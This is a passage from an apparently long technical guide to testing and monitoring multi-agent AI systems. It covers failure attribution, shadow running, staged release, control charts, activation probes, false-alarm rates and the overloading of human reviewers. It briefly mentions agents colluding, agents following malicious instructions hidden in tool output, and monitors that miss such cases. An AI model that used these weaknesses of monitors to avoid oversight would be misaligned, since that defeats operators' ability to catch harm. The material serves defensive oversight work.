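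Better logs help too. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving only what the agents had written, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. A method whose first guess is often wrong can still save a person time by narrowing the search to a few steps. On one part of TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the right step first 36% of the time and in its top five 78% of the time.

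Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 traces, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that low scores come largely from test sets that accept only one answer. In the misread insurance claim, for example, Zhang and colleagues' rule makes the triage agent's misreading decisive because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the overpayment. Chen and colleagues would instead choose the assessment agent's approval if that agent's job included checking the amount. Such cases are common. *AUDITA* (2026) found that in 58.7% of Who&When traces, a verifier or coordinator had stayed silent through the decisive error without being named as the culprit.

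An operator doesn't have to settle that argument, because it can repair both steps. But it does need to know whether a repair works, and the most direct way to find out is to run the case again. Shah's method returns to a chosen step, lets the agent decide again many times, and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. Suppose an agent looked up an order, decided to refund it, issued the refund and wrote a confirmation. Restarting from the lookup may prevent the refund in some runs, but only because the agent also makes the decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which a new attempt still changes the outcome, which here is the decision. The method found the planted cause in artificial examples. Shah has not tested it with tools that have real side effects, and re-running a case with a live payment tool could issue the refund again.

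### When no single step is responsible

Some failures require two mistakes. If the insurer overpays only when the triage agent misreads the amount and the assessment agent skips its check, correcting either mistake prevents the loss. Each agent therefore appears fully responsible, and the blame adds up to 200%. If either mistake alone would have caused the loss, correcting just one doesn't prevent it, so neither agent appears responsible.

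The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids these totals. It averages the difference an action makes over all the combinations of other actions that could accompany it. Shah uses it to divide responsibility when two mistakes are both necessary, and *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) uses it when two faults are each enough to cause a loss. The split is equal in both cases, so an operator can't tell from the shares alone whether repairing one fault would be enough. The operator should also keep the results of correcting each fault separately.

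Other failures come from diffuse causation, in which many reasonable actions add up to harm. Suppose 50 purchasing agents share a warehouse that holds 1,000 pallets. Each needs 20 pallets and sensibly orders 21. The warehouse receives 1,050 and overflows by 50. Correcting one agent's order still leaves an overflow of 49, so no single order is a decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to the correction that reduces the failure most, but here all 50 corrections reduce it equally. The Shapley value assigns one excess pallet to each agent, which is correct but doesn't identify a particular agent to repair. The useful repair is a rule for the group, such as a shared limit on the total order.

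Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, used Shapley values to estimate how much each agent's actions contributed to extreme events in simulated economies, markets and social networks. They replaced selected actions with safe ones chosen by experts, re-ran the simulation and measured the change in risk. Four agents acting over five time steps produce 20 actions and more than a million combinations, but a sample of 1,000 gave almost the same values as the full calculation. The results suggest that investigators may have to look further back in some systems than in others. With GPT-4o mini, most of the risk in the simulated economy had built up by about 30% of the way to the event, while in the simulated market it built up just before. Tang and colleagues also report that a few agents usually contributed most of the risk.

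This method needs an environment that can be rerun thousands of times. For a loss in a live market, the operator would have to use a simulation, and the division of blame would depend on how well the simulation matched the real market. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance who is accountable for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a single agent at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that a person remain responsible for any causal finding with serious consequences, since even a complete trace can be misinterpreted.

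### Shadow running

Running a system in shadow means giving it live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. Lenders often test a challenger model this way, and hospitals call it a silent trial. For the insurer, each new claim goes to both the current assessment agent and the new one. The current agent's decision takes effect, while the new agent's is only logged.

The software around the new agent has to let it read live data while blocking any action that would have real effects. Blocking is harder for an agent than for a model that only gives a score. If the agent orders a payment, the software can return a confirmation that the payment went through. But if the agent then checks the payment ledger and finds nothing, it may order the payment again, which it would not have done in real use. The software therefore has to record the simulated payment and include it whenever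 the agent reads the ledger.

Unlike replay, shadow running uses current inputs, including kinds of claim that didn't exist last year, and shows whether the new system can handle the real workload. Real inputs also make the test harder for a model to detect, although a poorly designed block on its actions could reveal the test.

The length of the run depends on three things:

- **The failure rate to rule out.** By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases, or eight days for an insurer with 400 claims a day.
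- **The cycles in the work.** Eight days would miss the end of the month and any seasonal storms.
- **The delay before outcomes are known.** If customers have 60 days to appeal, the results of a one-month run are complete only after three months.

The simplest comparison is between the two agents' decisions, but disagreement doesn't show which agent is right. If they differ on 150 of 3,000 claims, experienced staff should review those 150 without knowing which agent made which decision. They should also review a sample of the claims on which the agents agree, because two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. A language model can help compare long written answers. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise checking a model used as a judge against human reviewers, and again whenever the judge or the system changes.

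The insurer should also compare totals, such as the amount paid per day and the share of claims sent to a human. A new agent that refers 6% of claims instead of 3% may make a sensible decision each time and still double the human team's workload. Some comparisons remain impossible because the insurer may never learn whether the new agent would have been wrong to pay a claim that the current agent refused.

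A system running in shadow can't start a feedback loop, in which its outputs alter the conditions that later produce its inputs, because nobody acts on those outputs. The navigation agent described earlier could run in shadow for a year and correctly forecast 20 minutes for route A every morning, because no driver would see the forecast.

Shadow running also prevents the new agent from interacting with customers and other agents. In a conversation, the customer replies to the current agent. At each turn, the new agent sees a history it didn't create and suggests one message, so the test covers its next message but not a whole conversation. If the insurer runs new triage and assessment agents in shadow at the same time, each reads messages from the other's current version, so both could do well for months without ever exchanging a message.

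### Shadow environments

A shadow environment is a copy of the live setting in which several agents can act on one another without real effects. The insurer copies its claims database and message system, and the new triage and assessment agents read and write in the copy. If the assessment agent sends back too many forms, the triage agent receives them and can react. This could reveal a loop of rejected and resubmitted forms that couldn't appear when each agent ran in shadow separately.

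The insurer has to simulate whatever would have responded to the new agents. New claims can keep arriving from the live system, because the agents do not affect which roofs a storm damages. But a customer whose claim the live system has already paid will not answer a question from the copy, so a simulated customer has to. Simulated customers tend to be more patient and forthcoming than real people, as the previous section described.

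The copy also drifts from the live system. After a week, the new agents may have closed claims that are still open in reality, so live messages about them no longer make sense in the copy. Restoring the copy every night fixes the mismatch but erases any pattern that takes longer than a day to develop. One option is to keep two copies, restoring one nightly and letting the other run on with a larger share of simulated responses.

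The operator can measure the error this introduces by running the current agents in a separate copy. Their real results are known, so any difference between those and the results in the copy comes from the environment or from chance. If the current agents pay out 10% more in the copy than in reality, a similar increase with the new agents is no reason for concern. This check is less useful when the new agents behave very differently from the current ones, because they may reach situations that the current agents never encountered.

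### Staged release

In a staged release, unlike in replay or shadow running, real customers and other agents respond to what the new system does. The operator can check the results as the system handles a growing share of cases, and stop before most are affected. But a system that looks safe when it handles a small share of cases may be unsafe when it handles all of them.

The error-spread model in the section on acceptance testing shows why. With six readers per agent, each repeating an error with probability 0.2, one agent passed it to an average of R = 1.2 others, enough for it to spread without limit. Now suppose only new agents pass errors on, while old ones ignore them. If a share s of the agents is new and the two kinds are randomly mixed, then

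R = 6 × 0.2 × s = 1.2s

and the average number of agents with the error, counting the first, is 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1.

| Share of new agents | R | Average number with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 90% | 1.08 | No limit |

The threshold is 1/1.2, or about 83%. An operator who extrapolated in a straight line from the results at 10% and 20% would expect an average of about 2.8 agents at full release. The half-way check would seem to confirm this, since its average of 2.5 is not much above the 1.9 expected from that line.

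R grows in proportion to the share of new agents, so it gives a better warning. At a 10% release, the operator can inject harmless errors into the new agents' messages, count how many agents repeat each one directly, and multiply the average by ten to estimate R at full release. Even with 1,000 injected errors, that estimate would typically have a margin of about 0.2 either way, which is barely enough to distinguish 1.2 from 1. The method also assumes that the new agents will be just as likely to repeat errors when they are surrounded by copies of themselves.

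Later stages need longer checks as well as closer ones. At a 10% release, an error has almost certainly died out after two rounds. At 80%, the average number of new carriers falls by only 4% a round and takes 74 rounds to drop below 0.05. If a round lasts a day, much of the spread would come after a two-week pause had ended.

Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the evidence from simulation, isolated tests, a pilot and full use, and investigating any discrepancy before moving on. In a staged release, the operator should first write down what the simulation predicts at 10%, 20% and 50%, then check whether the live system matches those predictions at each stage, rather than only checking that no problem appears at 10%.

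### Comparing regions and periods

To measure the effect of a new system, operators often send each case at random to the old or new version. This works when the cases don't affect one another. Suppose a delivery company gives half its orders to a new dispatch agent and the rest to the old one, and both use the same couriers. The new agent claims the nearest couriers faster, so its deliveries take 25 minutes on average, while the old agent's rise from 30 minutes to 35. The new agent seems ten minutes faster, but if it handled every order, it could no longer gain time by taking couriers from the old agent, and the average could still be 30.

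Statisticians call this interference. The usual remedy is to assign cases that affect one another to the same agent as a group. The company could use the new agent for every order in some cities and the old one in the rest. If delivery times fall from 30 to 27 minutes in the cities with the new agent, and from 31 to 30 in the others over the same weeks, the new agent saves an estimated two minutes.

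Grouping also reveals patterns that a scattered release hides. In the error-spread example, an operator could place the first 10% of new agents in one office, where they read only one another's output. R inside that office would be 1.2 from the start. An error could spread through the whole office, but the other 90% of agents would be unaffected.

The drawback is that the number of groups matters more than the number of cases, because orders in the same city share weather, traffic and couriers. Suppose 20 cities have 10,000 orders each, with a correlation of 0.01 between orders in the same city. The correction used for similar test cases divides the 200,000 orders by about 101, leaving the equivalent of roughly 2,000 independent orders. Couriers who cross a city boundary also carry some of the effect into the next city, so the company should choose cities that are far apart or leave out orders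 near the border.

If there is only one region, the company can alternate between the old and new agents over time. It should choose the order of the periods at random, so that the new agent doesn't always get the quiet days. It should also ignore the first part of each period, when couriers are still where the previous agent sent them. The periods have to be longer than the effect takes to develop. Switching every day would reveal little about agents that take a month to adapt to one another. A false entry in a shared memory would also carry over into the next period unless the company kept separate memories for the old and new agents.

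Some systems can't be divided. If every region buys from the same national market, prices in one region respond to agents in all the others. The operator then has to rely on simulation and on careful monitoring as the release grows.

### What each method can reveal

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with stored responses | Different decisions on known cases, and the return of an old fault | Anything after the new system departs from the record |
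| Re-running from a chosen step | Whether correcting that step would probably have prevented a failure | Harm with no decisive step, and cases whose tools or partners can't be run again |
| Shadow running | Performance on current cases and under the real workload | Feedback loops, whole conversations and interaction between new agents |
| Shadow environment | Interaction between new agents, including loops and spreading errors | Real people's responses, and slow patterns if the copy is often reset |
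| Staged release, case by case | Real responses to the new system, and common failures | Thresholds above the current share, and the true effect when cases affect one another |
| Comparison by region or period | Effects of full use within a group, including interaction between its agents | Effects that cross groups or outlast a period, and small differences when there are few groups |

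## Monitoring the live system

Monitoring means measuring what a system does while it handles real cases. The operator compares the measurements with a record of the system's normal behaviour, called the baseline, and people investigate the differences. Monitoring covers the real customers, partners and updates that were not in any test, but it can find a harmful pattern only after the pattern has begun.

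### What to measure

A problem can appear in one agent, in the traffic between two agents, or only in the population as a whole, so an operator needs measures at all three levels.

| Level | What to measure | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Errors in spot checks, share of cases the agent passes to a human, tool calls that fail | A faulty update, or a kind of case the agent handles badly |
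| Link between agents | Messages per case, how often a case returns to an agent that has already handled it, time between message and reply | A loop, a deadlock, or an error that agents are passing on |
| Population | Share of agents making the same choice, concentration of orders or payments, how closely agents' actions move together | A new convention, dependence on one supplier, or agents all reacting to one signal |

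A single measure is often ambiguous. If the share of claims that an insurer's assessment agent refers to a human falls from 3% to 2%, the agent may have improved, or it may be deciding claims that it should refer. Staff can find out which by checking some of the claims it decided alone.

As with simulation results, an average can hide the worst cases, so it is better to track the slowest 1% of replies on each link separately. The operator can also keep estimating R, the average number of agents to which one agent passes an error, by tracing false claims that staff have already found.

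A common way to measure concentration is to square each share and add the squares. If purchasing agents divide their orders equally among five suppliers, the result is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one supplier gets 80% and the others get 5% each, the result is 0.65. Each agent may have had a good reason to prefer that supplier, but the company now depends on one supplier for most of its orders.

A company that governs all the agents can compute all these measures. In a shared marketplace, usually only the marketplace operator can see whether all the sellers' agents are raising prices together.

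### Why separate dashboards miss fleet patterns

Many companies give each agent or team its own dashboard. A change can be too small to notice on any of them and still be large in total. Suppose 50 purchasing agents each order about 20 pallets a day, with a standard deviation of 4 (the standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average). One day they all start ordering 22. For a single agent, that is half a standard deviation, well within its normal variation. If the agents' daily variations are independent, the total normally has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of

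4 × √50 ≈ 28

so a rise to 1,100 is about 3.5 standard deviations, and anyone watching the total would probably notice it at once.

Some patterns leave no mark at all on the separate dashboards. Suppose each agent still orders 20 pallets on average, with the same standard deviation of 4, but the agents have begun to react to the same price signal, so that any two agents' orders have a correlation of 0.1. Every individual record looks the same as before. But the standard deviation of the total is now

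4 × √(50 × (1 + 49 × 0.1)) ≈ 69

A warehouse with room for 1,100 pallets now overflows on about one day in 14, compared with about one day in 5,000 before.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar gap in the screens where people approve agents' actions. Each screen shows one agent's tool calls, but none shows the full chain of actions that one agent's work triggers in others. The paper is a catalogue of possible threats compiled with the help of generative AI, and it does not measure how often this gap causes harm.

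Collusion also spans several agents. Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) built NARCBench, a test set for detecting collusion, and proposed five ways to combine signs of deception inside individual agents into a judgement about the group.

### Control charts

A control chart is a graph of one measure over time, with an upper and a lower limit. The statistician Walter Shewhart developed it for factories. The operator picks a reference period in which the system worked normally, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the measure, and sets the limits at

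μ ± kσ

where k is usually 2 or 3. A value outside the limits raises an alarm.

If an insurer's agents normally exchange 5,000 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 200, then k = 3 gives limits of 4,400 and 5,600. An hour with 5,900 messages could mean a loop. An hour with 4,100 also raises an alarm, and could mean that some agents are stuck waiting for one another.

The reference period has to match the time being checked. Agents that exchange 5,000 messages an hour at midday may exchange 300 at night. If one chart covers both, its limits will be so wide that a loop could triple the night's traffic without triggering an alarm. The insurer needs separate baselines for day and night, and probably for weekends.

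### Fixed and adaptive baselines

A baseline goes out of date when agents learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this in a simulation with five agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents worked with 50 questions, of which 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed over time, as the answer to "What is the weather today?" does. Each agent began with the answers to a different fifth of the questions and learned the rest by asking the others.

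Learning was useful in this simulation. Agents that never replaced their existing answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent answers did much better, but their behaviour kept changing.

Helm and colleagues needed a single number for the chart, so they turned the agents' answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how much the group's answers differed between each pair of times. They then placed these times along a line so that those with similar answers were close together, and plotted the system's position on that line.

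With a fixed baseline taken from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents kept learning. An adaptive baseline, which recalculated the mean and standard deviation from the latest 200 steps, avoided most of them. However, an adaptive baseline can also adjust to harmful change that is slow enough, so the chart doesn't flag it.

An operator can run both kinds of chart. When a measure leaves its original range but stays within its recent one, someone should decide whether the agents have learned something useful. A fixed limit is better for anything that learning should never change, such as the number of large payments without a human signature.

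The simulation was simple, with all the agents running on the same model and able to talk to one another. Helm and colleagues also placed the points on the line after the run, using data from every step, whereas a live chart would have to fix its scale in advance. An alarm on a whole-system chart does not show which agent caused it, so staff still need the traces.

### How many false alarms to expect

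Even a healthy system sets off alarms. If a measure follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, it falls outside three standard deviations in 0.27% of checks. An operator that checks 200 measures every hour makes 4,800 checks a day, so it should expect

4,800 × 0.0027 ≈ 13

false alarms a day. That is about 390 a month, before anything has gone wrong.

Widening the limits to four standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one every three days, but the chart then misses more real changes. When a measure shifts by three standard deviations, a chart with k = 3 has a 50% chance of catching it at each check, while a chart with k = 4 has a 16% chance. Another option is to keep k = 3 and alert staff only when a measure is outside its limits twice in a row. If successive hourly readings are independent, this leaves about one false alarm a month, but it delays alerts by an hour.

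Real measures often don't follow the bell curve. Counts of rare events, for example, are occasionally high even when nothing is wrong. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most one value in nine can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, but that would still allow 533 false alarms a day. The operator should therefore run the charts through a normal month, count the alarms and adjust the limits. Alarms also arrive in bunches, since one busy morning can push up dozens of related measures. Grouping alarms that start together saves staff from investigating the same cause many times.

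### Automatic checks on single cases

A chart shows that a number has changed, but someone or something still has to examine the cases behind it. A monitoring model, which examines the behaviour of other models or agents and flags problems, can do part of this work. Operators usually combine monitoring models with simple rules.

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Software tests an exact condition, such as a payment above $5,000 with no signature | It finds only what somebody thought to write down |
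| Anomaly detector | A model learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ | Unusual behaviour may be harmless, and harmful behaviour may look usual |
| Language-model judge | A language model reads the trace and decides whether something is wrong | It can make the same mistakes as the agents |
| Internal-state probe | A small classifier examines the numbers inside a model while it works | The operator needs access to those numbers |

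Rule checks need few resources and are easy to explain. But no specification includes emergent patterns, so an operator can write a rule for the pattern itself only after someone has seen or imagined it. A rule about the result, such as a shared limit on the total order, can still help.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built an anomaly detector for groups of agents that uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The detector flags any agent whose activations differ too much from the average in runs without attacks. The researchers tested it on planted attacks and scored it by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct (1 is perfect). It scored 0.94, compared with 0.72 for detectors based on which agents send messages to which. When the agents worked at irregular times instead of in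 rounds, it scored 0.93 and the other detectors scored 0.38.

In these tests, attackers controlled up to 40% of the agents. The detector would have a lower F1 if attacks were rare, because false alarms would then make up a larger share of its flags. It also examines each agent separately, so it would miss the 50 purchasing agents that order slightly too much if each agent's activations looked normal.

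### The Barclays research system

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at the bank Barclays, tested a probe that examines a model's activations just before an agent acts. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on recorded tasks in which an agent could use tools. They broke down the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This lets people see which features led to a warning. In Gemma, for example, several of the features most associated with risk concerned passwords and logging in.

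One classifier used the features to estimate whether the next step needed a tool. Another estimated whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. Looking something up was usually low risk, while logging in or messaging an outsider was high risk.

For GPT-OSS, the risk classifier correctly labelled 90.3% of 987 tool calls, but labelling every call "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time, because 876 of the calls were low risk. The classifier's detection of high-risk calls is more informative. It caught 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS, with 20 false alarms, and 61 of 89 for Gemma. "High risk" describes the type of action, not whether the action was wrong, so a customer's ordinary password reset could count.

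In 75.3% of steps, the other classifier correctly identified whether GPT-OSS needed a tool. It flagged about three quarters of the cases in which the agent failed to call a tool it needed. This could be useful in a bank, where an agent might otherwise answer a question about an account without looking it up.

Tatsat and Shater found that a simpler probe using the raw activations predicted better on tasks like those it was trained on, but they kept the autoencoder because auditors can inspect its features. They also concluded that operators need to reset the thresholds for a new set of tools. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) gives a reason: what an internal signal implies about an agent's next action depends on what the agent has observed and which actions it can take.

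The tests used public data sets, not Barclays' own agents. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a Barclays system of this kind as a "research setup". *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a post by one of the paper's authors, argues that companies should use such probes alongside their existing checks, not in place of them. The post adds that companies can use their own probes only on open-weight models. With a closed model, they rely on the vendor to monitor its internal state. Because the Barclays probe examines one agent at a time, an operator would have to combine its results across agents to learn anything about the fleet.

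### From a good score to a useful alarm

A monitoring model can rank cases well and still make a poor alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested one probe on agents that had read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 out of a possible 1, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent followed the instruction. In the same test, thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20%.

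Results on another task were better. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a monitor that used both text and activations caught 64% of high-stakes messages, compared with 38% for one that used text alone. Activations can therefore add useful information. Operators should choose a monitor by how many harmful cases it catches at a false-alarm rate they can accept, because AUROC doesn't measure that.

An operator also needs enough harmless tasks to set a threshold. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent ones to be 95% confident that false alarms will affect no more than 5% of similar tasks. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold. The guarantee also assumes that live tasks resemble those used to set the threshold, and after an update they may no longer do so.

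### Checking a judge against people

An operator calibrates a monitoring model by having people label a sample of cases without seeing the model's verdicts, then comparing their labels with those verdicts. If a language-model judge gives each case a probability of being harmful, people should label as harmful about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8. If they label only 30% as harmful, the operator can correct the scores or raise the threshold for flagging a case.

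By labelling a sample of cases, staff can fairly easily estimate how many flags are correct, but not how many problems the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 cases. Staff label 200 of the flagged cases and find two real problems, which suggests about ten among all the flags. They also label 1,000 unflagged cases and find no problems. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 99,000 unflagged cases, or about 300, could be problems. The judge might therefore have caught anywhere from about 3% of the problems to all of them.

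To measure how many problems a judge misses, the operator needs cases with known problems. It can use past incidents, or inject faults into copies of real cases. Using past incidents may underestimate how many problems the judge misses, because the problems people have already found tend to be the obvious ones.

Human labels contain errors too. Two people should label some of the same cases, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The insurer should repeat the comparison when the judge or the agents change, and also when customers begin to submit new kinds of claim.

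### When the judge shares the agents' mistakes

Errors are correlated when different agents or models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. This matters a great deal for a judge, which is useful because it can be right when the agents are wrong.

Say an insurer handles 12,000 claims a month, and its triage agent misreads the amount on 1% of them, or 120. A judge rereads each document and also misreads 1%. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the agent's, it misreads about one of those 120 claims and catches the rest. If the judge instead runs on the same model as the agent and makes the same mistake on half of the 120, it misses 60 wrong amounts a month. The judge reads 99% of all documents correctly in both cases, so the insurer can't tell them apart from its overall accuracy.

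The insurer should therefore measure how often the judge catches the agent's actual mistakes. Using another vendor's model as the judge may help, although two models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. A different kind of check is often better, such as a rule that compares the amount with typical costs for that type of damage, because it doesn't depend on reading the same blurred figure correctly.

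An error in a shared file raises the same problem. If a judge checks a claim against the same file that misled the agents, it may confirm the claim, as the agents in the AI Village did with the empty contact file. The judge therefore needs access to the original evidence.

### Why most flags are false

When harm is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 daily events are harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9.5 harmful events a day on average and flags about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

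9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.94%

or fewer than one in a hundred.

Catching more of the harmful events barely changes this. If the monitor caught all ten, the share would rise only to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms changes it a lot:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |

One way to raise the share of flags that are real is to send every flag to a second monitor. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 9 real flags and 10 false ones remain, so 47% are real. Correlated errors weaken this check, just as they weaken a judge. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 false flags remain and fewer than 2% of the remaining flags are real.

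Monitoring only the areas where harm is more common also helps. If eight of the ten harmful events are among 2,000 large payments, running the original monitor only on those payments would produce about 28 flags a day, and more than a quarter would be correct. Another safeguard, such as a cap on small payments, would be needed against the other two harmful events.

The same calculation applies to the Barclays probe. In its test with GPT-OSS, 7% of tool calls were high risk and 71% of the "high" flags were correct. If only one call in 1,000 were high risk, and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

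Repeated checks produce more false alarms. As Gao shows, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate that checks a harmless task ten times has a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm, if the checks are independent. With 20 checks, the chance is 64%. An operator who reads "5% false alarms" in a vendor's description needs to know whether the rate is per step, per message or per task.

### Overloaded reviewers

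The monitor in the example produces about 1,009 flags a day, which people have to review. At three minutes per flag, this takes 50 hours. Three reviewers who each work seven hours can examine 420 flags a day, so nearly 3,000 unexamined flags build up over a five-day week. If the reviewers try to examine every flag the same day, they have 75 seconds for each.

Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that human review is hard to scale when a company adds users quickly. Nguyen and colleagues list approval fatigue as a threat, in which people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without looking. Adding agents can make this worse, since one task may generate a separate request from each agent. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become overloaded before humans have time to intervene.

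The low base rate of real problems makes this worse, because a reviewer who has dismissed 100 flags and found one real problem has learned that dismissing flags is nearly always right. The company's records may show that a human reviewed every flag, even if the reviewers no longer read them properly.

The operator can test whether review still works by mixing realistic cases with a known problem into the queue and counting how many of these planted errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 out of 40, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence range of about 59% to 87%. Comparing busy and quiet days is even more useful. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 planted errors on quiet days and 11 of 20 on busy ones, the operator has good evidence that the workload is too high.

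A few precautions make the results more reliable:

- The software must block any real effect, so that approving a planted payment doesn't send money.
- The errors should vary in difficulty. A payment of $9 million for a broken window tests only whether the reviewer is awake.
- Planted errors should be rare. The reviewers normally see nine or ten real problems a day, and 20 planted ones would triple that number and might make them unusually alert. With two a day, a test of 40 takes 20 working days.
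- The operator should also plant some harmless cases that look suspicious. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The operator can also test the monitor and reviewers together by planting errors in the events that the monitor examines. If the monitor flags 95% of harmful events and reviewers recognise 75% of those, the combined process catches only 71%.

When reviewers can't keep up, the operator can hire more of them, raise the threshold for flagging or reduce the number of cases that agents handle. It can also rank the flags by possible loss and check a random sample of the rest. Whatever it chooses, it should decide in advance what happens to flags that nobody has examined. If flagged actions go ahead automatically after a few hours, some will go ahead without review when the queue is overloaded.

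### Six kinds of monitoring

Technical measures and flags cover only part of what an operator may need to watch. For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, which the examples here apply to an insurer.

| Kind | Question | Example for an insurer |
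|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of claims that the agents assess correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Delays and failed connections between agents |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Can attackers misuse the system? | Hidden instructions in documents that customers upload |
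| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Whether the agents send refusals within the legal time limit |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people more widely? | Whether one region loses access to affordable cover |

None of the six kinds is specifically about interaction between agents, and one emergent pattern can fall under several. For example, a loop of rejected and resubmitted claims slows the service, frustrates customers and may make the insurer miss a legal deadline. If a different team watches each kind and nobody compares the results, the insurer has the same problem as with separate dashboards, which miss patterns across the fleet.

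Human factors came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Their report records what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test which monitoring methods work or estimate how common each difficulty is.

### What practitioners say is missing

Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lack trusted standards for monitoring and often don't know what to measure. They asked how to set a baseline and how far a measure can move from it before someone should act. Good labels for live cases often arrive late or not at all, which makes it hard to tell whether accuracy has fallen.

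Logging is also difficult, especially in systems with many agents. Different parts of a system may keep separate logs, and messages take time to travel, so no one can record the state of every agent at the same instant. If two agents' clocks differ by three seconds, the combined log may show a reply before the message that prompted it, and an investigator could mistake the effect for the cause. Putting the same case number on every message in a case helps staff follow it without relying on the clocks.

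Companies also see little of what happens outside their own systems. Participants said they could not see what third-party applications did with their data. If employees use AI services through personal accounts, their employer may not know that an agent is involved.

The complete traces needed for replay can put privacy at risk, because they may contain medical records, bank details and private conversations. An insurer could keep only daily totals, but its staff could not then find the cause of a bad decision. Removing names does not always protect users, because the times and details of an agent's activities can still help identify its user. A reasonable compromise is to keep totals for a long time and full traces for a short time, with strict limits on who can open the traces. Privacy commitments to business customers can also stop a company from sharing records with other companies that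 face the same problem.

Cost limits how much an operator can check. If a language-model judge costs half a cent per event, checking 100,000 events a day costs $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year, excluding reviewers' pay. Judging a random 5% of events would cost about $9,000 a year, but if ten events a day are harmful, the sample would include only one every two days on average. Running cheap rule checks on every event and using the judge only for large or unusual cases is a better use of the money. It is still worth judging a small random sample of the remaining cases, because it may reveal a problem that the rules don't cover.

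Participants also said that it was hard to hire people who can run such monitoring, and that incentives to report incidents were weak. Some said it was unclear what their organisation planned to do after finding an anomaly.

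## Acting on an alarm

The main argument against relying on monitoring is that most of the damage may be done before anyone responds to an alarm. Reid and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that failures by agents are especially risky because humans have fewer opportunities to intervene. How much harm an alarm can prevent depends on how fast the damage grows compared with the delay in responding.

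### How long a response takes

The delay has three parts. Detection lasts from the start of the harm until someone notices the alarm, decision lasts until someone chooses a response, and action lasts until the response takes effect.

Suppose an insurer's agents start paying false claims. Detection takes 10 minutes, decision 30 and action 5, for a total of 45. If the insurer loses $1,000 a minute, it loses $45,000. But if the loss starts at $1,000 and doubles every five minutes, as it might when agents pass an error to one another, the total is

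$1,000 × 2^(45/5) = $512,000

Cutting the decision time to 10 minutes reduces the steady loss to $25,000 and the doubling loss to $32,000. A faster decision saves far more money when the damage compounds.

The choice of chart also affects the delay. An hourly control chart takes half an hour on average just to reach its next reading.

### Knight Capital and the flash crash

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012, even though its staff saw something wrong almost at once. According to the US market regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. When the market opened on 1 August, that server kept sending orders even after the customers'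 orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to millions of orders to the market. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold.

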